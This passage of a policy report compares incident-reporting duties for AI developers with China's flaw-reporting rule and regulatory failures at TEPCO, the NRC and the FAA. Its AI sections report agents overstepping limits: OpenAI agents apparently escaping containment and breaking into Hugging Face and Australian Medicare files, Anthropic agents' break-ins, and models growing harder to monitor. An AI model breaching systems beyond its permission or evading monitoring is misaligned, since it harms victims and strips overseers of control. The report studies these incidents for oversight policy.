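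Virkkunen explained why to Portuguese journalists three days later. The companies had filed incident reports, she said, but the Commission still lacked complete information and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

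She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic apparently found its three break-ins only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to check more than 140,000 old test runs.

The Commission has not announced a violation or a fine. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. A group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament has urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to removing models from the market. Uuk reports that the group also wants the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about their computing power and test results. GovAI says that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers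 to share the lessons with one another.

Even so, the European duty did more than the American ones in this case. California decided that OpenAI had nothing to report, but the EU received a notice and has since asked questions that it can enforce with fines.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 15 weeks after the intrusion.

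Even if OpenAI found out on the last day of August, it took ten days to tell the government. That would have missed the EU Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches and New York's future 72-hour deadline, though the incident might not have met New York's definition. OpenAI could still have met California's 15-day deadline. As with Anthropic's visa applications, most of the delay probably came before the company knew anything was wrong.

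OpenAI does not appear to have had any specific duty to tell Australia. In December 2025 the Australian government decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead of passing a general AI act. Under its data breach law, an organisation must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected if someone gains access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. The critical infrastructure law requires operators to report cyberattacks, within 12 hours in the worst cases. Both laws place the duty on the victim, which may not know it has been attacked, and neither was written to cover a developer whose agent gained access.

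OpenAI therefore seems to have told Australia because it chose to, or because it expected the story to come out. It may have told no one else. LawAI notes that the company has not said whether it reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. The Code does not clearly limit serious breaches to those with European victims. Officials in Brussels would need to know about a breach involving files in Australia because the same model might be on sale in Europe and might do the same thing there, although a company could reasonably question that need.

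The Australian government had a strong reason to find out what had happened, because the agent had reached its own files. Its Parliament held a hearing in October, which officials in Washington had no power to cancel. Australian officials would have much less reason to care if a developer reported a model's dangerous abilities before any incident. They would also have less power than European officials, since Australia has no comparable law for fining a model's developer or ordering changes to the model.

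### Channels between governments

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for sharing information about AI incidents. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American military, and the United States could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened.

A channel of this kind does little to restrain a president who is protecting a developer. It connects governments, so a company's report still goes through its own government first. The president could leave out an embarrassing incident, and China would have to discover it independently. Even then, China might not tell the American public. It might keep the information for its own use or trade its silence for something else.

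The International Health Regulations offer a partial remedy. They require a government to tell the World Health Organization about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The organisation can also consider information from other sources, such as doctors or the press, and ask the government to confirm it. A similar body for AI could accept reports directly from developers, employees and victims, so it would not have to wait for the home government.

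No such body exists for AI. The nearest public record may be the OECD's incident monitor, which lists the Hugging Face attack. The summary in its entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is labelled "AI generated" and carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Such a record helps count known incidents, but it cannot include one that a company and its government have kept secret.

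Several proposals would go further. Virkkunen is seeking global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and the campaigners who wrote to EU leaders want them to support a Technology Stability Board proposed by Canada, according to Uuk. OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting, and LawAI thinks the EU's rules could help shape them. Common standards would make it easier for a developer to send the same report to several governments. This would help the companies too, since definitions now differ almost everywhere.

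Governments can also share the reports they receive. The AI Act lets the Commission give confidential information to foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. This would help an honest American agency that lacked a good law of its own. But if the incident embarrassed the President, sharing the report would warn him. His officials could promise confidentiality and then use the report to identify the employee who had talked.

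### Whether a second government would help

If the White House obtained the phone-breaking model from the earlier example and used it to read American opponents' messages, the developer would probably not have to report this to the EU. The model is not on the European market, the government would call its work national security, and EU law on fundamental rights does not generally protect an American politician from his own government. If the White House also read a German minister's messages, the developer would find it harder to justify not reporting, but it could still rely on the military exclusion. The EU's rules are useful against accidents, but much less useful against a government that deliberately uses a model against its own citizens.

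A foreign regulator also depends on what the developer tells it. Outsiders can sometimes supply missing information, as in the RubyGems case, but there they found traces on a public website, which purely internal use would not leave. An employee could write to the AI Office, which opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. But if he worked in California and his employer found out, he would have to rely mostly on American law to keep his job.

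A home government can stop even an honest developer from reporting to other governments. The Commerce Department's June letter would have barred a European official from testing Anthropic's best models without a licence. The letter concerned use, so Anthropic could still have described an incident to the EU. But American export controls can also cover technical information, and a future order might be broader. Employees on classified work could not tell the EU or California about it.

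China has similar rules. Since 16 October it has required exporters to register transfers of certain technologies in advance, and it has proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Each government has a legitimate reason for such rules, because these details could help a foreign attacker. But the rules would also let each government decide which foreign regulators learned about its developers' mistakes.

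The US government can also put pressure on the regulator. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen EU digital rules, from entering the United States. The EU has not repealed the AI Act, and its November questions show it is still willing to press American developers. But requesting information carries little risk. The Commission would find it harder to withdraw an American model from sale if doing so risked a tariff on European cars. Australia, which relies on the United States for its defence and shares intelligence with it, would probably find such a decision harder still.

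The second government may want the model too. By July, Anthropic had agreed to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, analyse Mythos, and the European Commission was negotiating terms for its own tests, EFE reports. The Commission wanted to avoid endangering essential infrastructure and to keep Anthropic from learning sensitive information. A careful tester would have these concerns, and no evidence suggests that the EU wanted to use the model against anyone. The Commission is a safer recipient than the NSA because it has no spy service of its own.

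The EU's member states have spy services, and reports can reach national authorities where appropriate. Italy, for example, has given part of this role to its National Cybersecurity Agency, which is under the prime minister's authority. If Mythos could find flaws in a rival's systems, a national government might be as tempted as the US government was. An official who hoped to get access from Anthropic would also have a reason not to fine the company.

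A report sent to several governments is harder to suppress because all of them would have to stay silent, but this helps less if they share an interest in the technology or fear the same president. Governments are most likely to act independently when their own citizens are in danger, as foreign regulators did when they grounded Boeing's 737 MAX before the Americans did. The European Union would therefore have more reason to act if a faulty agent put a European hospital at risk than if the White House hacked an American politician's phone.

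## China's rule that software flaws be reported to the state

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. The ministry must pass the reports to the police, who hack targets inside China, and to an agency that shares such information with a branch of the country's civilian spy service. No public evidence traces a flaw from its report to its use in an attack, but few reporting duties give recipients information with such an obvious use.

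### Why a flaw serves both defence and attack

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker make it do something its maker did not intend, such as hand over stored passwords. If the maker knows about the flaw, it can write a patch, and security companies that know can learn to detect attempts to exploit it. If only an attacker knows, they can break into any exposed computer that runs the program, and defenders do not know what to look for. A technical description of the flaw helps engineers patch it, but it also helps hackers exploit it before the patch is ready.

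*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that software flaws soon stop being useful to hackers. It cites an estimate that software makers took about nine days to patch a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. A spy agency that read a report on the second day would then have a week to use the flaw, plus however long users took to install the patch. Because flaws are useful so briefly, an agency that hacks regularly needs a steady supply of new ones, which a reporting duty can provide.

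### What the regulation requires

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued the regulation together in July 2021. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a summary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, set out different duties for different groups:

- Makers of hardware and software must check and fix flaws in their products, and report them within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, they must tell that supplier too.
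- Network operators must repair flaws in their own systems, but the summary lists no duty to report them to MIIT.
- Other organisations and individuals may report flaws voluntarily. The regulation encourages them to tell the maker and to file with several state databases, one of which belongs to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian spy service.

The regulation also limits whom researchers can tell. They may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they first assess with the maker whether early publication is needed and report to MIIT and the police. They may not publish tools for exploiting flaws, and during major national events they need police approval to publish any flaw. They may not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

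Some well-known accounts describe the duty too broadly. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. Microsoft said the government had to be told of a flaw before the product's owner, according to The Record's *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements*. Under the rules that Duan and Xie describe, the maker reports the flaw, so it knows about it before the government does. In practice, the difference matters less, because a researcher who wants a flaw fixed will tell the maker, which then has two days to tell the ministry.

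Under the 2021 rules, a maker that refused to correct a violation, or whose violation caused serious harm, could be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $77,000 at the time), and the person in charge up to 100,000 yuan. According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the regulation was still among China's main cybersecurity rules that year.

The Chinese government said it wanted to index flaws accurately and stop companies from leaving Chinese users exposed. Both aims are reasonable. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* argues that the rules leave room for opportunistic attacks but also serve other purposes. Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, warned in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* that storing unpatched flaws in one place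 gives other countries something valuable to steal. That risk would remain even if the Chinese government were honest. She said the greatest danger was that other governments would copy the rule. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 has a narrower version, which requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

### Where the reports go

MIIT's platform does not publish the flaws it receives. The regulation requires the ministry to share them with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that coordinates responses to cyberattacks.

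CNCERT/CC runs an older database and shares it with partner organisations, which are supposed to use it to protect their customers. Cary and Del Rosso found the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau on the list of partners. The list also includes Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem, and a university centre that researches both attack and defence. A company that reports to a civilian industry ministry may therefore be indirectly informing a spy agency.

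| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Makers report flaws to MIIT | The regulation; membership lists that include some foreign companies |
| MIIT passes them to the police and CNCERT/CC | The regulation |
| CNCERT/CC shares flaws with the MSS office in Beijing | The database's charter and list of partners |
| State hackers use flaws that arrived this way | Inference from the recipients' work and from trends in attacks |

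Cary and Del Rosso base the last step partly on incentives, arguing that organisations with hacking missions "would be negligent" not to use the reports. This is plausible, but they could not see inside MIIT's platform, which is open only to Chinese citizens with a Chinese phone number. They could not establish who may read which reports, or how much detail the MSS office receives before a patch comes out.

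The police receive the reports more directly, because the regulation itself makes them a recipient. Cary and Del Rosso think the police could use the flaws for law enforcement and surveillance inside China. This resembles the earlier example of a minister who wants to read his rivals' messages, except that in China the police get the information automatically by law. No public evidence shows that the police have used a particular report in this way.

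The MSS also collects flaws through its own database, and the database's private partners must submit flaws to keep their membership. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 people who look for flaws and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the requirements for all 151 partners that the MSS receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. These figures depend on the companies meeting their quotas.

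The best evidence that the MSS has exploited reported flaws predates the 2021 rule. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and concluded that the ministry had probably passed serious flaws to its hackers while delaying their publication in the public database. The ministry later altered its data, which makes an innocent explanation harder to believe.

The new system also seems to do less for defenders than it could. Between 2018 and 2020, CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as factory machinery. In 2022 it published ten. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported flaws in its products to MIIT but heard nothing back about those that others had found. The ministry's silence would be hard to explain if it only wanted flaws fixed. But one company's account is weak evidence, and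 CNCERT/CC may have published less because it was waiting for patches.

The system probably helps Chinese defenders in other ways. If security companies can read the reports, they can learn to detect attacks before a patch exists. MIIT also helps makers of mobile apps fix their software. A recipient of the reports can do this defensive work in good faith and still pass the most useful flaws to its hackers.

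### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that programs around the world use to record their activity. On 24 November he reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. A computer scientist quoted by Asia Financial said Apache released a patch by 6 December, several days before the flaw became public. ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* reports that the ministry heard about the flaw from a third party on 9 December.

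Two weeks later MIIT suspended its cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days of telling Apache, Chinese officials would have known about a way into computers across the world about ten days before the patch.

Alibaba may not have broken the regulation. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, noted that the rule only "encourages" companies to report flaws in other people's software. But a company that builds Log4j into its own products also has a flaw in those products, so the rule could be read as requiring a report. MIIT may also have expected more from Alibaba Cloud because the company was a partner in the ministry's system for sharing information about threats.

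The suspension was milder than a fine in that it took no money from the company, but it could have cost Alibaba Cloud business, and the company promised to improve its compliance. Chen had followed the usual practice for getting a flaw fixed, and his employer lost a government partnership because nobody had also told the ministry. Other Chinese companies therefore had good reason to report more than the rule's text required, much as American AI developers had reason to heed the White House's demand for incident reports in October 2026.

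### Did Chinese hackers use more unknown flaws?

Microsoft (2022) said in its *Digital Defense Report* that hackers based in China had used more zero-days, or unknown flaws, over the previous year. According to SecurityWeek, it said the increase "likely reflects" the first full year of the reporting rule. Microsoft can see attacks on a very large number of computers, so its observation deserves some weight, but its explanation is much less certain.

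Microsoft's five possible examples are weak evidence. Cimpanu (2022), in *Microsoft says Chinese APTs used the most zero-days last year*, pointed out that the flaws were in products hackers had attacked repeatedly for years. Hackers were using at least two of them before the regulation took effect on 1 September 2021. Microsoft had reported in July that Chinese hackers were exploiting one, in the file-transfer program Serv-U, and American agencies traced attacks using another to August. A company could have reported these flaws to the MSS voluntarily, but the mandatory rule cannot explain attacks that began before it took effect.

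An increase could have other explanations. Cimpanu noted that Chinese agencies can buy flaws from private contractors who will keep quiet. On a Lawfare podcast, Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council stressed how many people China can assign to the slow, manual work of finding flaws. China had also kept more of this talent at home since 2017, when it stopped researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests. Investigators count only the attacks they detect, so better detection can raise the count without any increase in hacking.

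The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) goes further than Microsoft, stating as fact that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future (2023) was more cautious, writing that China's policy on flaws had "likely enabled" its hacking groups to share tools and the developers who supply them. Cary and Del Rosso rely partly on Microsoft's report and on testimony to the commission, so these sources are less independent than they appear. Cary and Del Rosso also acknowledge that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend.

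Some reported flaws probably reach Chinese hackers, given what the MSS did before 2021 and who receives the reports now. The evidence does not show how many do, or that the regulation caused the rise in attacks.

### How American agencies decide

The United States does not generally require companies to report undisclosed flaws to the government, but its spy agencies find and buy flaws themselves. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it "for operational or intelligence gathering purposes", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in MDL's *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter* (2017). The government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

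The board that decides has ten members: the White House budget office, the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of Defense, Justice, State, Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat. An agency that submits a flaw recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret, and the others can object. If they cannot reach a consensus, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Every year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

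This gives agencies that defend banks and power grids a chance to argue with those that hack foreign governments. The Chinese regulation has no comparable step. But every member of the American board works for the President, and none represents software companies or the public. The process also has exceptions, such as when an agency buys a hacking tool under a confidentiality agreement and may not be free to tell the maker about the flaw it uses.

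The government has published the charter, the list of members and the factors they consider. Andi Wilson of New America, a think tank, welcomed this openness but objected that the process relied entirely on executive action, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). A President could therefore rewrite it without Congress. In 2019 Congress required annual figures on the process, mostly in classified form, but left the process under the President's control. According to an unclassified report for 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws. The report did not include the number kept, so outsiders cannot tell whether disclosure is the normal outcome.

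### From software flaws to AI capabilities

A report of an AI capability is usually less dangerous in the wrong hands than a report of a software flaw. A skilled hacker can use a detailed report of a flaw without further help from the company, but an official who reads that an AI model can break into almost any phone still needs access to the model, as American agencies obtained with Mythos. He has to persuade, pay or force the developer to provide it, which gives the company a chance to refuse or go to court and its employees a chance to object.

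Some reports from AI developers are closer to the Chinese case because they contain information a government could use. A developer might describe a previously unknown flaw that an agent used to escape, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or the steps a model gave for making a pathogen. The government could use the flaw at once, and could use the prompt with an ordinary customer account. Details of how a company trained its model could also help a state laboratory build its own model, if it had enough computing power.

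The two kinds of report also overlap when AI models find software flaws. In 2017 China started competitions to automate the discovery, exploitation and patching of flaws. The head of the security company Qihoo 360 called the technology an "assassin's mace", a weapon that could offset a stronger rival's advantages. If a Chinese company used a model to search its own products, the 2021 regulation would require the company to report the flaws the model found. The state could then benefit from the model's abilities without having access to the model.

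In one respect, AI capabilities are more tempting than software flaws, because they stay useful longer. A spy agency may have only days or weeks to use a flaw before users install the patch. A model that can find new flaws remains useful after makers have patched the old ones, so an official could spend months negotiating for access and still get what he wanted.

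## Reporting failures in nuclear power, aviation and banking

Spy agencies have little use for reports of cracked reactor parts, faulty aircraft or weak banks, so officials who regulate nuclear power, aviation and banking have less reason than China's police to exploit what companies tell them. These officials have still ignored or mishandled serious warnings. Because those failures ended in scandals or deaths, inquiries later published far more of the record than outsiders can see in most AI cases.

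Some of these regulators lacked the capacity to act. Others were uninformed because a company's reports were missing, false or incomplete. Still others shared the company's interest in continuing to operate.

### The tip about Fukushima

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, staff at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest utility, hid cracks in its nuclear reactors from the government. Inspectors from General Electric (GE) told a TEPCO manager about any crack they found, and the manager decided whether to tell senior officials. Managers may have feared that they would have to shut down a reactor for more checks, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco in-house probe reveals division chiefs' coverup role* (2002).

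A list of cases from TEPCO describes some methods of misreporting. In one case, signs of cracks appeared in the English version of an inspection report but not in the Japanese version. In 1989 inspectors found cracks in a steam dryer, which removes water from steam before it reaches the turbine. TEPCO told the ministry about the serious cracks the next month, but left the others out of its Japanese records and falsified the date of discovery.

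The government should have learned of the problem on 3 July 2000, when a GE employee wrote to the regulator, then part of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. He gave his real name and address. The ministry contacted TEPCO the next day, and TEPCO replied that it could not confirm the problem. Officials inspected the plant in September and found nothing, according to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement* cites sources who said TEPCO had destroyed the inspection records and repaired the equipment.

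On 25 December officials asked again, in writing, and sent TEPCO documents that included the informant's name and signature. This broke the government's policy on protecting informants and gave others at GE and TEPCO a good reason not to write to the ministry.

The inquiry then moved slowly, as TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* records. TEPCO took more than seven months to give a formal answer about the steam dryer. In June 2001 the regulator suggested that TEPCO ask GE for information, and GE replied that the man in charge at the time had left the company. The regulator had also asked about the wrong reactor in a second allegation, about a missing wrench, and nobody confirmed the mistake until May 2002.

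After the regulator questioned GE as well, GE told TEPCO in May 2002 that there might be 24 further cases. The final count was 29, at 13 of TEPCO's 17 reactors. The regulator published them on 29 August 2002, almost 26 months after the tip. Four days later TEPCO announced that its chairman and president would resign.

Officials said they had needed time to protect the whistleblower and had not known whether they had the right to investigate, according to *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuke Info Tokyo. The first explanation is hard to believe, since they had given TEPCO his name. The second has some merit, because most of the false records came from utilities' voluntary inspections, which Japan made mandatory only after the scandal. But officials had been able to inspect the plant in September 2000, and they could have questioned GE much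 sooner.

The ministry also had a reason to avoid a scandal, because its job included promoting nuclear power. In January 2001 Japan made a new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) responsible for nuclear safety, but put it inside the same ministry, newly renamed the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. According to Modern Power Systems, the ministry appeared to have cooperated with TEPCO by never formally ordering new inspections, since a formal order would have been public.

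The utilities had political ties too. The Japan Times reported that at least 228 directors of nine power companies gave 33.9 million yen to the ruling party's fundraising arm in 2001, and that directors of the same rank gave nearly the same amount. TEPCO said these were private gifts, but one of its former directors said they were effectively a corporate donation. The donations do not prove that anyone asked for leniency.

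NISA initially found no problem in 14 of the 29 cases and possible breaches of technical requirements in six, so it could fairly say that many were minor. According to Nuke Info Tokyo, though, its assurance that the plants were safe relied on TEPCO's own calculation. Worse cases later emerged. TEPCO had pumped compressed air into a containment vessel so that it would pass a leak test, and had to shut that reactor for a year as a penalty. In 2007 the company admitted falsifying data on nearly 200 occasions between 1977 and 2002. The three-year limit on punishment had passed, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*.

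When the scandal broke, NISA told the utilities to inspect their own plants, according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002). Fukushima and Niigata prefectures hurt TEPCO more by withdrawing their consent to its plan to use plutonium fuel. They had cooperated with nuclear development until then, but their residents lived beside the reactors, and they could act once the facts were public.

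In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima plant that the informant had written about, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", as quoted in DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012). The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, yet gave it no specific instructions.

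By the time of the 2011 tsunami, the main failure was that the regulator had the information and the power to act but lacked the will. In the 1990s it had lacked the information because TEPCO's reports were false. The commission used "collusion" to mean a long and comfortable relationship, which is looser than the bargain described in formal theories of collusion. In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator outside the ministry.

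### Splitting the US Atomic Energy Commission

The United States had tried to remove the same conflict of interest in 1974. For twenty years the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had promoted and licensed civilian nuclear power while also making the country's nuclear weapons. Congress abolished it and made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for licensing and safety. Research and weapons went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC's five members had fixed terms, and by law the President could remove them only for cause, protections that the White House's Super Intelligence Force lacks.

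The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) no longer had to promote nuclear power, but it inherited most of its staff and habits from the Atomic Energy Commission. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so it wasn't seriously damaged. The NRC knew about the event, but nobody clearly warned other plants about the operators' mistake.

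In March 1979, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted. President Carter's commission of inquiry found that the NRC still showed signs of the AEC's promotional outlook and had no systematic way of learning from the incidents that plants reported. Splitting the AEC had given officials fewer reasons to ignore a report, but the NRC still needed people to read the reports closely enough to recognize which near misses mattered.

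### What Boeing told its regulator

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar fault, killing 157.

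The fullest inquiry is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after 18 months of work. Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the plane had flight-control software called MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. As a result, most MAX pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash.

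Boeing's account to the FAA was incomplete. During flight tests, the company changed MCAS so that it could move a control surface on the tail about four times as far, but it did not update its hazard assessment to match. According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found that FAA flight-test staff had heard about changes to the system, but the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not.

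In 2012 a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he called the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react in four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but it could find no record of telling the FAA.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. A jury acquitted one of those pilots in 2022.

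Besides relying on Boeing's reports, the FAA lets qualified Boeing employees check on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. About 1,500 Boeing staff worked in this programme, while the FAA office overseeing them had a few dozen. The FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it has to delegate some of this work. But Boeing pays the employees who do this checking. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and training. One of the employees who represented the FAA agreed that the company could treat MCAS as an addition to an existing system.

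Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves statement*, two leading Republicans on the committee were less critical, saying that the Inspector General's timeline showed the FAA had followed its certification process, and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-examined.

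The two parties' views on compliance were closer than they sound. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that none of the gaps in its analysis of MCAS broke any rule, and an FAA draft review reached the same conclusion in February 2019. The Democrats thought this showed that the rules were inadequate. A company can meet its legal duties and still leave its regulator uninformed. OpenAI was in a similar position when California officials decided that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the state's definition of a reportable incident.

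### The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew that MCAS was a serious problem. On 7 November 2018 it sent airlines an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the tail surface moved by itself. Officials had removed the only mention of MCAS from the draft. The FAA later said that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Three days after the directive, under pressure from airlines, Boeing told them what MCAS did.

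On 3 December the FAA estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes during the fleet's 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, even if pilots had the new directive. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described this as one crash every two years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

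The FAA's own numbers make this decision look less reckless than the figure of 15 crashes suggests. That figure covered an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, there would be one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years (4,800 × 30 ÷ 15). Roughly 350 aircraft flying for seven months would add up to about 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix would be about 2%. Officials may have considered that tolerable for a temporary risk.

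The FAA had assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. Boeing's simulator test was evidence against that assumption, but the FAA apparently had not seen it. Lion Air's experience also cast doubt on the assumption. One crew had recovered from the same fault with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and the crew on the aircraft's next flight had crashed. Boeing's omissions before certification may therefore have made the FAA's later calculation too optimistic.

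The FAA has refused to say who in its leadership knew about the estimate. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told investigators he was not familiar with the details. He worked from 2013 to 2017 at a trade association that represents Boeing and other aerospace companies, which also meant he had no part in certifying the MAX. In February 2019 he and other FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". On 1 March, nine days before the second crash, the FAA agreed to evaluate Boeing's proposal that pilots need only read about the updated MCAS, but warned that the company was proceeding at its own risk.

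Other countries then acted before the FAA did.

| March 2019 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds the MAX. The FAA says it may keep flying. |
| 12 March | Britain, France, Germany, Australia, Singapore and others ground it, followed by the EU's aviation regulator. That evening the FAA says it sees "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". |
| 13 March | Canada grounds it, and the FAA follows at 3 p.m. |

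The FAA could legally have grounded the aircraft at any time, but its officials said they were waiting for data. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed them that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in a position that allowed MCAS to activate. Bahrami then told the FAA's acting head that they needed to ground the fleet.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, some of the FAA's own engineers thought they had enough evidence to act. They recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation because the crashes looked alike, but officials in Washington and Seattle decided against it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. Waiting for evidence is reasonable in principle, but the FAA was regulating one of America's biggest exporters, which may have made its officials more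 cautious about grounding the plane than about letting it fly. No public evidence shows a bargain between them and Boeing.

Most foreign regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's certification when they let the Boeing 737 MAX fly, and they acted on their own only after a second crash, which was public knowledge.

### A reporting system outside the regulator

American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA without identifying themselves to the FAA. The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

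The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised leniency, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports with money from the FAA. Its analysts read each report, call the pilot if they need to know more, and then remove any identifying details. They return the slip with the pilot's name, so NASA no longer has a record of who wrote the report.

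The FAA may not use reports made to NASA to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Under a safe harbor, a pilot who broke a rule by mistake and told NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA warns the FAA and manufacturers about urgent hazards and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database.

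This arrangement gives people more reason to report and to be candid when they do, but it does not make the regulator act. In November 2018 a MAX captain told NASA that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", and the FAA did not ground the aircraft in response. But the report was in a public database, so journalists could find it without a leak within days of the second crash.

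AI companies would be much harder to keep anonymous. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity because there are many thousands of pilots, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of the model would often identify the company.

### Silicon Valley Bank

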